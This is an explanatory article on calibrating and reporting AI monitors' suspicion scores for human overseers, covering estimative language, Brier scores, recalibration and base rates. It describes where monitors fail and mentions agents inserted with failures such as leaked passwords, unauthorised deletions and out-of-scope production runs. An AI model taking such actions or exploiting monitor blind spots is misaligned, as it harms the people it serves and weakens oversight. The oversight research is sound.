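# Translating AI Systems' Graded Confidence into Categories Human Overseers Can Act On

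## From a computed probability to a human decision

An AI system that checks another AI system's work usually produces a graded judgment, such as a 30% chance that an agent's action was harmful or a suspicion score of 7 out of 10. The human overseer who receives that judgment can respond in only a few ways, such as letting the action stand, looking closer or shutting the agent down. The judgment reaches the overseer as a report, which may be a word, a colour, a level or a number, and a badly designed report can make a good judgment useless. Intelligence agencies faced this problem long before AI developers did, and a case from 1961 shows much of what can go wrong.

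### The Bay of Pigs report

Soon after John F. Kennedy became US president, he asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to review a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, the Chiefs agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of working. In their written evaluation of 3 February 1961, they left out the number and wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later explained that he and his colleagues had expected people to understand "a fair chance" as "not too good". Kennedy understood it as favourable odds. Some 1,400 exiles landed that April and lost, and Kennedy later resented that his military advisers had not stated their doubts more clearly.

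The story is slightly oversimplified. The 30% figure comes from Wyden's 1979 account of the invasion, but Philip Tetlock's retelling, which *Vague verbiage in forecasting* repeats, gives 25%. The Chiefs were also judging a landing at the city of Trinidad, and Kennedy moved the operation to the Bay of Pigs in March. The Chiefs' wording alone did not cause the invasion either. *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998) recounts that Kennedy was under pressure because Guatemala wanted the exiles out by the end of April, the rainy season was coming, and Castro was due to receive Soviet-built jets. The Chiefs saw the plan as the CIA's responsibility and toned down the doubts of Gray's committee.

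The memorandum's wording did obscure a number, though. It gave a "favorable assessment" of the chance of initial military success and, shortly afterwards, a "fair chance" of ultimate success. Those are different probabilities, but a hurried reader could apply the more favorable phrase to both. The same thing happened a few weeks later. Officers who inspected the exiles' training camp put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15, and reported that the attack would fail without surprise. Together, these statements cap the chance of success at about 15%, but the Chiefs then told the president that the plan "could be expected to achieve initial success".

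Any graded judgment passes through the same five steps on its way to an action:

1. Someone, or some system, computes a probability. The Chiefs settled on about 30%.
2. The author of the report sorts it into a category. Gray's was roughly "not too good", which might as easily have held 15% or 40%.
3. The author labels the category: "a fair chance".
4. The overseer reads the label. Kennedy read good odds.
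5. The overseer acts.

A fault at any one of these is enough. The Chiefs' estimate may have been sound, but that made no difference because the writer and the reader understood the label differently.

### Monitors, judges and the people behind them

In AI oversight, the estimate comes from a machine. A monitor is an AI system that scores another system's behaviour for problems. A judge is an AI model that grades an output against a standard, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies monitor the agents they use internally. After an agent has acted, the monitor reviews the agent's transcripts and flags suspicious ones. Human reviewers then decide whether the flagged activity is a real concern and choose a response.

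Monitors often produce a score. In the experiments of *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), a monitor is a language model with a prompt. It reads the record of an agent's behaviour, reasons in writing, and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The researchers chose that scale because it did significantly better than a yes-or-no verdict when false alarms had to stay rare, so the gradations carry information. But a 7 does not necessarily mean a 70% probability. The researchers also recorded a 5 whenever a monitor refused to answer or gave no readable score, so someone who sees only a 5 cannot tell whether it means middling suspicion or no judgment.

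Giving overseers every score and transcript is impractical, mostly because there are far too many to read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. People review about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, after automated filters have narrowed them down and AI models have written summaries. Monitors flag only one or two of every thousand transcripts, so people review at most one transcript in a million. If each flagged transcript took five minutes to read, reading a week's worth would take more than 200 people working full time.

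Adding reviewers would help only up to a point, because attention wears out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited resource that each escalation depletes, making the reviewer more likely to approve things by reflex. Its results come from modelling, not studies of people, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also lists decision fatigue among the well-studied ways human scrutiny fails when agents work faster than people can review. The overseer therefore gets a short report, but a score alone would be of little use to anyone who does not know how often a 7 turns out to be a real problem.

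### What makes a probability good

A probability here is a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) that measures how strongly the available evidence supports a claim. The agent's action either was harmful or was not, so a single case cannot show that 30% was the right figure. That takes a long run of cases, which shows two separate qualities of the probabilities.

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. If a monitor is well calibrated, about 70% of the cases it rates at 70% turn out to be true. Discrimination is the ability to give true cases higher probabilities than false ones.

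A system can be well calibrated without discriminating well, and vice versa. Suppose 10 of 100 transcripts record real sabotage. Monitor A gives every transcript a 10% probability of sabotage. It is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 10% of them record sabotage, but its scores don't help anyone choose which transcripts to read. Monitor B gives 60% to each of the 10 bad transcripts and 40% to each of the 90 harmless ones. It discriminates perfectly, because sorting the transcripts by score puts all the sabotage at the top. But it is terribly calibrated, since the share of transcripts that record sabotage is 100% among those scored 60% and zero among those scored 40%.

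The Brier score puts both qualities into one number. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with a true case coded 1 and a false case coded 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of cases, pᵢ is the probability for case i, and oᵢ is its outcome. Lower scores are better. A perfect system gets 0, and one that always answers 50% gets 0.25. Monitor A is off by 0.9 on each of the 10 bad transcripts and by 0.1 on each of the 90 harmless ones, so its score is (10 × 0.81 + 90 × 0.01) / 100 = 0.09. Monitor B is off by 0.4 every time, so its score is 0.16.

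So A, the useless monitor, has the better Brier score, but a developer should still prefer B. With enough past cases to learn from, the developer can convert B's 60% to nearly 100% and its 40% to nearly 0%, which brings its Brier score close to zero. No such adjustment can fix A, because its outputs don't distinguish the transcripts.

### When a probability is high enough to act on

Even a perfect probability does not settle what to do. The overseer also needs to know what a mistake costs in each direction.

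Suppose there are two options, acting and holding back. Acting costs C, whether or not the judgment is true. Holding back costs nothing if the judgment is false, and a loss L if it is true; acting prevents that loss. If the judgment has probability p, the expected cost of holding back is p × L, against a certain cost of C for acting. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p × L > C, or p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the action threshold. If a review costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50, the threshold is 1/50, so the review is worth making whenever the probability is above 2%. At 30%, skipping the review has an expected loss of 15, fifteen times the cost of reviewing. At 1%, the expected loss is 0.5, so the overseer does better not to review the transcript.

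The formula's result is only as accurate as its two inputs. It assumes that acting always prevents the loss. If reviewers catch the problem half the time, a review saves only half as much on average, and the threshold doubles to 4%. C is also hard to estimate. When people can review 50 transcripts a week and thousands are waiting, reviewing one transcript means leaving another unread, and C has to account for that.

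Whether a probability counts as high depends on the decision. A 30 per cent chance of success is poor odds for an invasion, but a 30 per cent chance of sabotage is high enough to justify a check that takes a few minutes.

### Poets and mathematicians

Intelligence officers had also found that people read the same words of likelihood differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent argued for fixing the meanings of a few such words. Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the drafting of the US government's main intelligence assessments. In 1951 the board had agreed to call a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Kent what odds he meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour, which surprised the official, who had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board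 what odds they had meant. Although they had worked on the wording together, their answers ranged from odds of 20 to 80 at the lowest to 80 to 20 at the highest.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, set out to repair this with a chart. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, then gave that up, because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and readers would not catch them. On the second try they began with the numbers and kept five grades, which work out at roughly these ranges:

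- 87% to 99%: "almost certain"
- 63% to 87%: "probable"
- 40% to 60%: "chances about even"
- 20% to 40%: "probably not"
- 2% to 12%: "almost certainly not"

They reserved "possible", with no adjective in front, for things that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. (The chart has holes. Taken literally, it has no word for 15%.)

Some colleagues liked the chart, some laughed at it, and some opposed it. Kent called the opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians", and admitted that "poets" was not a compliment. The poets held that writing about human affairs can convey likelihood only in general terms. They valued the flavour of phrases like "may well" and thought artificial definitions would give language a bogus precision. Their better argument was that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and a reader who does not think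 in odds will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer expresses it. Kent accepted this point but deplored it. He replied, in effect, that an estimator who avoids committing to odds also avoids responsibility for the estimate.

Kent also acknowledged a difficulty with his own scheme in a footnote. If something important has a 30% chance of happening, a writer following his chart would call it "improbable", and the reader would probably come away with a much more negative view than the writer intended. This is the reverse of the Bay of Pigs error, in which Kennedy was too hopeful about a 30% chance, because a reader who sees "improbable" may underestimate a danger.

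Kent's efforts did not prevail against the poets, according to the CIA's later introduction to his essay. Friedman and colleagues point out that the US National Intelligence Council was still making the poets' argument in 2007, when it defended verbal estimates on the ground that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". To test whether the extra precision carries information, Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into common verbal categories and found that this consistently made them less accurate.

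By then the agencies had adopted a chart after all. Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, is the standard for written analysis across the US intelligence agencies. In its current form, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), it requires analysts who express a likelihood to use one of two sets of terms. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies.)

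| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The directive strongly discourages mixing the two sets of terms, and analysts who mix them must add a note that the paired terms mean the same thing. It also separates likelihood from confidence, which is how well founded the judgment is, so an analyst may not put "high confidence" and "likely" in the same sentence. Under these rules the Chiefs would have had to call success "unlikely" or "improbable", and Kennedy could hardly have read either as good odds.

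An official list of probability terms may go unused. The 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election included such a list, but Friedman and colleagues observe that its key judgments contain none of the listed terms. A former analyst recalls in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments he wrote or edited followed the ICD 203 framework. This is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with the 2017 assessment. He proposes replacing the framework's seven bands with four.

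For an overseer of AI agents, the lowest category in ICD 203's list is too broad. With an action threshold of 2%, a transcript at 4% deserves a review and one at 1% does not, but both fall under "almost no chance".

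## Getting a trustworthy probability out of an AI monitor or judge

Distinguishing a transcript scored at 4% from one scored at 1% is useful only if the monitor's probabilities are accurate. The method a developer chooses for getting graded confidence from a language model affects both the financial cost and the quality of those probabilities.

### Five ways to get a number

Language models write in small units called tokens. Before writing each one, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A developer can therefore stop a judge just before it writes its score and read the probability it assigns to "1", "2" and so on. Developers can also get a number in four other ways.

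| Method | How the developer gets the number | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Read the model's probabilities for each possible score | No extra runs, but the provider must expose the probabilities |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number, say from 0 to 100 | A few extra tokens; works with any model |
| Repeated runs | Run the same prompt ten times and count how often the same verdict comes back | Ten times the computing; works with any model |
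| Activation probe | Train a small statistical model on the judge's internal activations | Very little per case, but it needs labelled cases and access to the model's internals |
| Several models | Give the case to different models and average their scores | The sum of the models' prices |

Developers don't have to build these from scratch. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *UQLM*, present a free software package that covers most of them and can combine them in a weighted average. (Models can also express confidence in words, which brings problems of its own.)

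### What the top score leaves out

Many judges report only the score they end up writing, which is usually the one with the highest probability. Suppose a monitor rates two transcripts for suspicion from 1 to 10. For transcript X, it puts 90% of its probability on a score of 3 and 10% on a score of 9. For transcript Y, it puts 55% on 3 and 45% on 9. Both transcripts get a 3, although the monitor came close to giving Y a 9. The expected score, which weights each score by its probability, separates them:

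X: 0.90 × 3 + 0.10 × 9 = 3.6

Y: 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × 9 = 5.7

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that, on any scoring scale, two probability distributions can have the same most likely score but different expected scores. The proof puts probability 1 − ε on one score and ε on another, where ε is less than one half. Changing ε within that range changes the expected score but not the most likely one.

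The theorem does not show that the expected score preserves all the information in a monitor's distribution over scores. A monitor that puts all its probability on 6 and one that splits it evenly between 3 and 9 both have an expected score of 6. If the overseer wants to see everything that rates 8 or more, the total probability on 8, 9 and 10 is a better summary. It is 0% for the first monitor and 50% for the second.

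Wang and colleagues counted how often a judge's separate scores for two answers conflicted with its choice when it compared them directly. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, using expected scores on a finer scale cut these conflicts from 23.3% of pairs to 14.9%. An older method that also uses token probabilities reached 15.8%, so most of the gain came from using those probabilities. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the expected score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

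In the same paper, when the researchers used expected scores, judges did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. This is awkward for monitors that reason in writing before they score. A likely explanation is that a judge that has just written an argument for a 3 puts nearly all its probability on 3, so the token probabilities no longer reflect its earlier uncertainty.

### Overconfident judges

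Most of the evidence on judges' calibration is based on the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort judgments into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of judgments in its bin.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the confidence of 14 models judging 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. GPT-4o chose correctly 49.7% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, and its stated confidence was off by 39 percentage points on average. The error was larger when confidence was calculated from ten repeated runs (47 points) or token probabilities (45 points). Repeated runs measure consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake all ten times gets a confidence of 100%. DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger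 judge, had an error of 12 points when it stated its confidence and about 7 with either alternative.

Stated numbers are also much coarser than they look. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. For every model, the three most common values made up at least 78% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 in 68% of cases and was right in only 79% of those. On a scale from 0 to 20, every model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better, but a scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse.

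Some newer models are better calibrated on some tasks. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most of the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points, but GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was off by only 0.1 points. But *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that newer models were not always better calibrated and that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna answered multiple-choice questions about court rulings, some of which had no correct option. When no option was correct, it still chose one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Good calibration on one task is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another, especially when the second task allows for a situation that the first did not.

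### Reading confidence from a judge's activations

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, avoided asking the judge altogether. They took the activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) from a middle layer of the judge at the last token. They then trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict whether the judge's verdict was correct. The training minimised the Brier score. These are the calibration errors, in percentage points, with Llama 70B as the judge:

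| Test set | Stated confidence | Ten repeated runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 13.1 | 20.8 | 2.5 |
| PPE Preference | 12.1 | 22.6 | 4.7 |
| JudgeBench | 14.5 | 24.3 | 7.7 |
| RewardBench | 4.5 | 5.2 | 6.7 |

The probe was trained on other examples from the two PPE sets, so JudgeBench and RewardBench are the harder test. It did well on JudgeBench but came last on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the RewardBench result to how easy that set is, because a judge that is nearly always right can report very high confidence every time and look well calibrated. The probe's estimates are more cautious. It needs about a tenth of the computation that repeated runs do.

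A better calibrated probe was not much better at finding the judge's mistakes. The usual measure of this ability is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one; guessing gives 50%. On JudgeBench, the probe on Llama 70B estimated how often the judge was wrong much more accurately than stated confidence did, but its AUROC was 58.1%, against 58.0% for stated confidence.

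A probe can also detect harm directly instead of checking a judge. In preliminary experiments in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a linear probe with 5,377 parameters recognised harmful prompts better than the far larger language models used as monitors. Both kinds of probe need labelled training cases and access to the model's activations, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have. Developers may also have to retrain the probe whenever they update the model.

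### Sixteen models as monitors

Most of these studies test judges on questions with known answers. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (July 2026) tests them on a task closer to what a monitor does. Apollo, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, took real sessions in which AI agents wrote code and had another model insert a failure into each, such as a leaked password, exposed personal data, an unauthorised deletion, an ignored instruction or a security hole. This produced 2,904 complete session records, called trajectories. Sixteen models then used a scoring guide to rate the failure in each trajectory from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible).

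These scores rate how severe a failure is, not how probable it is, a distinction covered in a later section. But the study still shows what goes wrong when models turn transcripts into graded scores of any kind.

Apollo Research compared the models' scores with reference labels in two ways. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well a model ranks the trajectories, with 1 for a perfect match, which matters to an overseer who wants to read the 50 worst cases. The mean absolute error measures how many points a model is off on average, which matters to an overseer who reviews everything above 8. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rank correlation of any single model, at 0.90. Even the strong models were off by nearly a point on average.

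The models also differed systematically in how strict they were. Claude models often identified a violation correctly and then discounted it, for example because the work was internal. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 discounted less. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give high scores whatever the context, while Gemini 3.5 Flash often graded whether the agent had finished its task. In one trajectory, an agent assigned to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which changed data in ways that were hard to reverse. The reference score was 8, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it a 2, Opus 4.8 a 5 and GPT-5.5 a 7. In another, an agent saved a website token that was public by design. The reference score was 2, and Opus 4.8 gave it a 3 and GPT-5.5 a 7. A rule to escalate scores of 7 or higher would therefore escalate both cases with GPT-5.5 and neither with Opus 4.8.

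Letting the models reason at length before answering raised the rank correlation of small models by 0.06 to 0.09 but made little difference to the largest ones. Nearly every model was better at rating deletions than other types of failure, and most were worst at rating ignored instructions.

Averaging scores from different models worked better than averaging repeated runs of one model. Repeated runs cancel random variation in a model's scores, but if the model is too lenient, the average of ten runs will be too. Different models have different biases, which partly offset each other. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 together reached a rank correlation of 0.91 and an average error of 0.85 points, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the correlation to 0.92. These gains are small and somewhat inflated, since Apollo picked the best combinations using the same data it scored them on. The savings may matter more,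 since Apollo found that two cheap models often beat an expensive one. Its recommended cheap pair costs $0.044 per trajectory, against $0.42 for Opus 4.8.

The main objection to the study is that models also made the reference labels. Apollo used a longer process in which several models scored, reviewed and corrected each label, knowing which failure had been inserted. The study therefore measured a model's agreement with other models, not necessarily its accuracy. This especially affects the result about averaging, since averaged scores may match the labels partly because the labels also combine several models' judgments. Apollo's staff checked 100 labels by hand and agreed with 99, which suggests that gross errors are rare but would not reveal a bias that the staff shared. The finding that some models are stricter than others is more reliable, because it does not depend on which labels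 are correct.

Averaging also has a ceiling, because models share many of their errors. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; with independent errors, that would have happened less than once. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) got a similar result, with ten judges worth about 3.5, and found that mixing model families and prompts did not eliminate the shared errors. An overseer who learns that ten out of ten models agree should not take that as near-certainty.

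### Turning a score into a probability

Whichever method a developer picks, the raw scores still need recalibration, which means checking how often past cases with each score turned out to be bad. Recalibration takes three steps.

People collect labelled cases by establishing the truth about a sample that the monitor has already scored. The sample should come from the kind of work the monitor will watch, but it need not be huge. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 ways of adjusting judges' scores to match human ratings. Fitting the adjustments to all the available labels instead of a tenth of them reduced the average error by only 4.3%. Those ratings ran from 1 to 5, however. Where bad cases are rare, a sample's usefulness depends on how many bad cases it contains, and a few hundred transcripts may contain hardly any.

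**Fit a monotone mapping.** A monotone mapping from scores to probabilities never gives a higher score a lower probability. Two kinds are common. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

log-odds of the new probability = a × (log-odds of the old one) + b

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the fit for one group of answers multiplies the log-odds by 0.25 and then subtracts 0.45, which turns a confidence of 99.9% into 78%.

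Isotonic regression assumes nothing about the curve's shape except that it never falls as the score rises. It starts with the observed frequency at each score and merges neighbouring scores that break this rule. For example, if 10 of the 50 transcripts that scored 6 were bad (20%), but only 6 of the 40 that scored 7 (15%), the method pools them, and both scores now mean 16 out of 90, or about 18%. With few cases, isotonic regression can overfit to chance results: if the only two transcripts that scored 10 were both bad, a 10 will mean 100%. *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for AI agents, uses Platt scaling for this reason, although isotonic regression had a slightly better Brier score in its test.

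**Developers should check the mapping on held-out cases**, which are labelled cases that were not used to fit it. If the mapping is sound, its probabilities will be well calibrated on these cases too. When there are too few labelled cases to set any aside, developers can divide them into five parts, for example, then fit the mapping on four, check it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for checking.

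A monotone mapping cannot reorder cases, so it cannot improve discrimination. In *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026), Platt scaling cut the calibration error of an agent's confidence score from 46 points to less than 1, but decisions based on a threshold did not improve because the researchers had already tuned the threshold to the uncalibrated score. Recalibration helps when someone has to read the number or compare it with an action threshold calculated from costs, because that threshold (C/L) is a probability and a raw score is not.

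A mapping can also fail on a new task. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, moved mappings between eight kinds of task, such as mathematics, summarisation and coding. Platt scaling fitted on the old task did harm in 34% of the transfers, compared with 9% for a simpler adjustment fitted on 16 labelled cases from the new task. Most of their judges were small models and each task had only 40 items, so the exact rates may not carry over. But they also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabelled cases alone, so somebody has to label some new cases whenever the work changes, including after deployment.

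### When bad cases are rare

Real sabotage is too rare to provide many labelled examples, so developers often build calibration sets in which bad cases are common, for instance by inserting failures, as Apollo did. A probability that is right for such a set will be far too high in ordinary use, so the developer has to correct it for the share of bad cases there (the base rate).

The correction is easiest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. By Bayes' rule,

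odds that the case is bad = likelihood ratio × base-rate odds

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often bad cases get this score than harmless ones do. Take a score that means 90% in a calibration set where half the cases are bad:

1. A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1.
2. The base-rate odds in the set are 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 9.
3. In ordinary use, 1% of cases are bad, which is odds of 1 to 99.
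4. The new odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11.
5. Odds of 1 to 11 are a probability of 1/12, or about 8%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose 45% of bad transcripts and 5% of harmless ones get this score. If half of 1,000 transcripts are bad, 225 bad ones and 25 harmless ones get the score, so 90% of the transcripts with that score are bad. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts are bad, 45 bad ones and 495 harmless ones get the score, so only about 8% of those 540 are bad.

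| Share of cases that are bad | What the "90%" score means |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

Only at the lowest of these base rates does the score fall below the 2% threshold for a review.

Skipping this correction leads to large errors. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) compares one detector's results on three datasets. In two of them, nearly all the cases were genuine, and the detector's flags were right 95.5% of the time on average. In the third, where 10.5% were genuine, its flags were right 18.3% of the time, close to the 17.7% predicted by Bayes' rule. Similarly, a detector of hijacked AI agents in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of cases were attacks, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one.

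The correction assumes that only the share of bad cases changes, while the distribution of scores within bad cases and within harmless cases stays the same. Inserted failures may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the likelihood ratio too high. The detectors in the hijacking study also flagged harmless sessions more often when they resembled attacks, so a calibration set with only ordinary sessions will make false alarms look too rare.

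The correction also magnifies small errors near the top of the scale. If the score should correspond to 95% in the balanced set instead of 90%, the corrected figure is 16% instead of 8%.

Finally, someone has to estimate the base rate, which takes more than reviewing a few transcripts. If 1% of transcripts are bad, a random sample of 50 will contain no bad ones about 60% of the time. But a rough estimate can be enough to act on. If a developer knows only that the base rate is between 0.5% and 2%, the "90%" score means the transcript has a 4% to 16% probability of being bad. That whole range, though wide, is above a review threshold of 2%, so the overseer should review the transcript.

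## How much accuracy is lost when probabilities are sorted into categories

A monitor may give a transcript an 8% chance of recording sabotage, but an overseer whose screen shows only "low", "medium" or "high" sees "low". Transcripts at 1% and 30% get the same label if "low" runs up to a third. Replacing exact probabilities with a smaller set of categories, called coarsening, reduces accuracy. For a well-calibrated monitor, a short calculation gives the size of the loss.

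### The cost for calibrated probabilities

A category might hold equal numbers of transcripts rated 20% and 40% likely to be bad. If those probabilities are calibrated, 30% of the transcripts are bad, so an overseer who sees only the category can do no better than to estimate 30% for each one.

A calibrated probability p has an expected Brier score of p × (1 − p). The score is 0.16 for the transcripts at 20% and 0.24 for those at 40%, or 0.20 on average. Treating them all as 30% raises the average to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. This increase of 0.01 is the variance of the probabilities within the category, because each is 0.1 from the mean and 0.1² = 0.01.

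The same holds for any set of categories. Write m for the mean of the category that contains p, and o for the outcome. Then

(m − o)² = (p − o)² + (m − p)² + 2(m − p)(p − o)

Now average over all cases. For calibrated probabilities, o averages p, so the last term averages zero. That leaves

Brier score after sorting = Brier score before sorting + average of (p − m)²

and the average of (p − m)² is the variance within categories. An overseer who reads a category as some number r instead of its mean pays a further (m − r)². If the overseer in the example took the category to mean 50%, the mistake would add 0.04, four times the cost of the sorting itself.

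If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the K categories are equally wide, the variance within each category is 1/(12K²). The expected Brier score before sorting is 1/6, so the proportional rise from sorting is 1/(2K²).

| Number of equal categories | Rise in Brier score | Rise as a share of 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0208 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.0093 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 0.0033 | 2.0% |
| 7 | 0.0017 | 1.0% |
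| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.5% |

Doubling the number of categories cuts the loss by three quarters. By this reckoning, seven categories are nearly as good as exact probabilities.

The Brier score is lenient about small probabilities, however. Moving a forecast from 50% to 52% costs 0.0004, and so does moving one from 1% to 3%, although the second change triples the apparent danger. Logarithmic scoring treats them differently. Its penalty is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Replacing a calibrated p with m raises the expected penalty by

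p × ln(p/m) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − m))

which depends on the ratios between the probabilities as well as the distance between them. The move from 50% to 52% costs 0.0008 and the move from 1% to 3% costs 0.0092, more than eleven times as much. In the extreme case, a report that rounds 0.4% down to 0% incurs an infinite penalty if the event happens.

### What happened to 888,328 forecasts

Real forecasts are neither perfectly calibrated nor evenly spread. The main evidence on how sorting them into categories affects their accuracy comes from Friedman and colleagues' analysis of records from the Good Judgment Project. Starting in 2011, the project's volunteers competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The data cover 1,832 people who each made at least 25 predictions in a tournament year, and 380 yes-or-no questions, such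 as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. Everyone answered with a numerical probability.

The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its category and rescored it. With three equal categories, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. Each set of categories represented a way intelligence reports express likelihood. The two-category set represented phrases like "we assess", which imply only that a claim is probably true. The three-category set represented low, moderate and high confidence, which analysts often use as if they were levels of probability. The seven-category sets represented either the current ICD 203 bands or an older official list with equal bands.

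Forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the researchers calculated the percentage change in the Brier score for each question, then took the mean and median across questions. Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers each year.

| Categories | All forecasters, mean loss | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, mean loss | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
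| Seven, ICD 203 bands | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven, equal | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three, equal | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Two, equal | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

Every figure except the 1.9% is statistically distinguishable from zero. The average forecaster therefore loses a good deal of accuracy when forecasts are sorted into two or three categories, but little when there are seven.

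The table's 562% is an average of percentage increases, which can be very large on easy questions because the starting score is close to zero. If calibrated forecasters put an event at 0.5%, their expected Brier score is about 0.005, and rounding to 25% adds 0.06, a rise of about 1,200%. The 562% can't be the rise in superforecasters' average score, which was 0.093. That would bring it to 0.62, and nobody who says only 25% or 75% can score worse than 0.5625. The medians better reflect the typical question, though a median rise of 141.7% is still a large loss.

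Better forecasters lose more, partly because their starting scores are small. They can also often justify probabilities close to 0% or 100%, which are far from the midpoint of a wide category, and their finer distinctions carry more information. With two categories, untrained people working alone lost 15.0% on average and trained teams lost 48.6%. Friedman and colleagues point out that good forecasters don't necessarily lose more. A forecaster who was excellent at separating likely events from unlikely ones but poor at making distinctions within each group would score well and lose little from coarsening.

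The losses are also larger than the theoretical ones (31.4% versus 12.5% for two categories), partly because so many forecasts are at the ends of the scale, with about 19% at exactly 0% or 100%.

That crowding explains why ICD 203's bands do better than seven equal ones. ICD 203's bottom band ends at 5%, while the bottom equal band ends at 14%. If a forecaster gives 0% to something that does not happen, equal bands turn the 0% into 7.1%, which adds 0.0051 to the Brier score. ICD 203 turns it into about 2.5%, which adds 0.0006. If forecasts were evenly spread, the loss from ICD 203's bands would be about 2.0%, twice the loss from equal bands, because "likely" and "unlikely" are each 25 points wide.

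ICD 203's narrow bands at the ends of the scale come with a loss of accuracy in the middle. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the study, covered 764,448 forecasts on 288 questions. It found that ICD 203's bands worsened accuracy on 72% of questions, compared with 68% for equal bands. The ICD 203 losses were therefore more frequent, though smaller on average.

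### Easy questions and near-certainties

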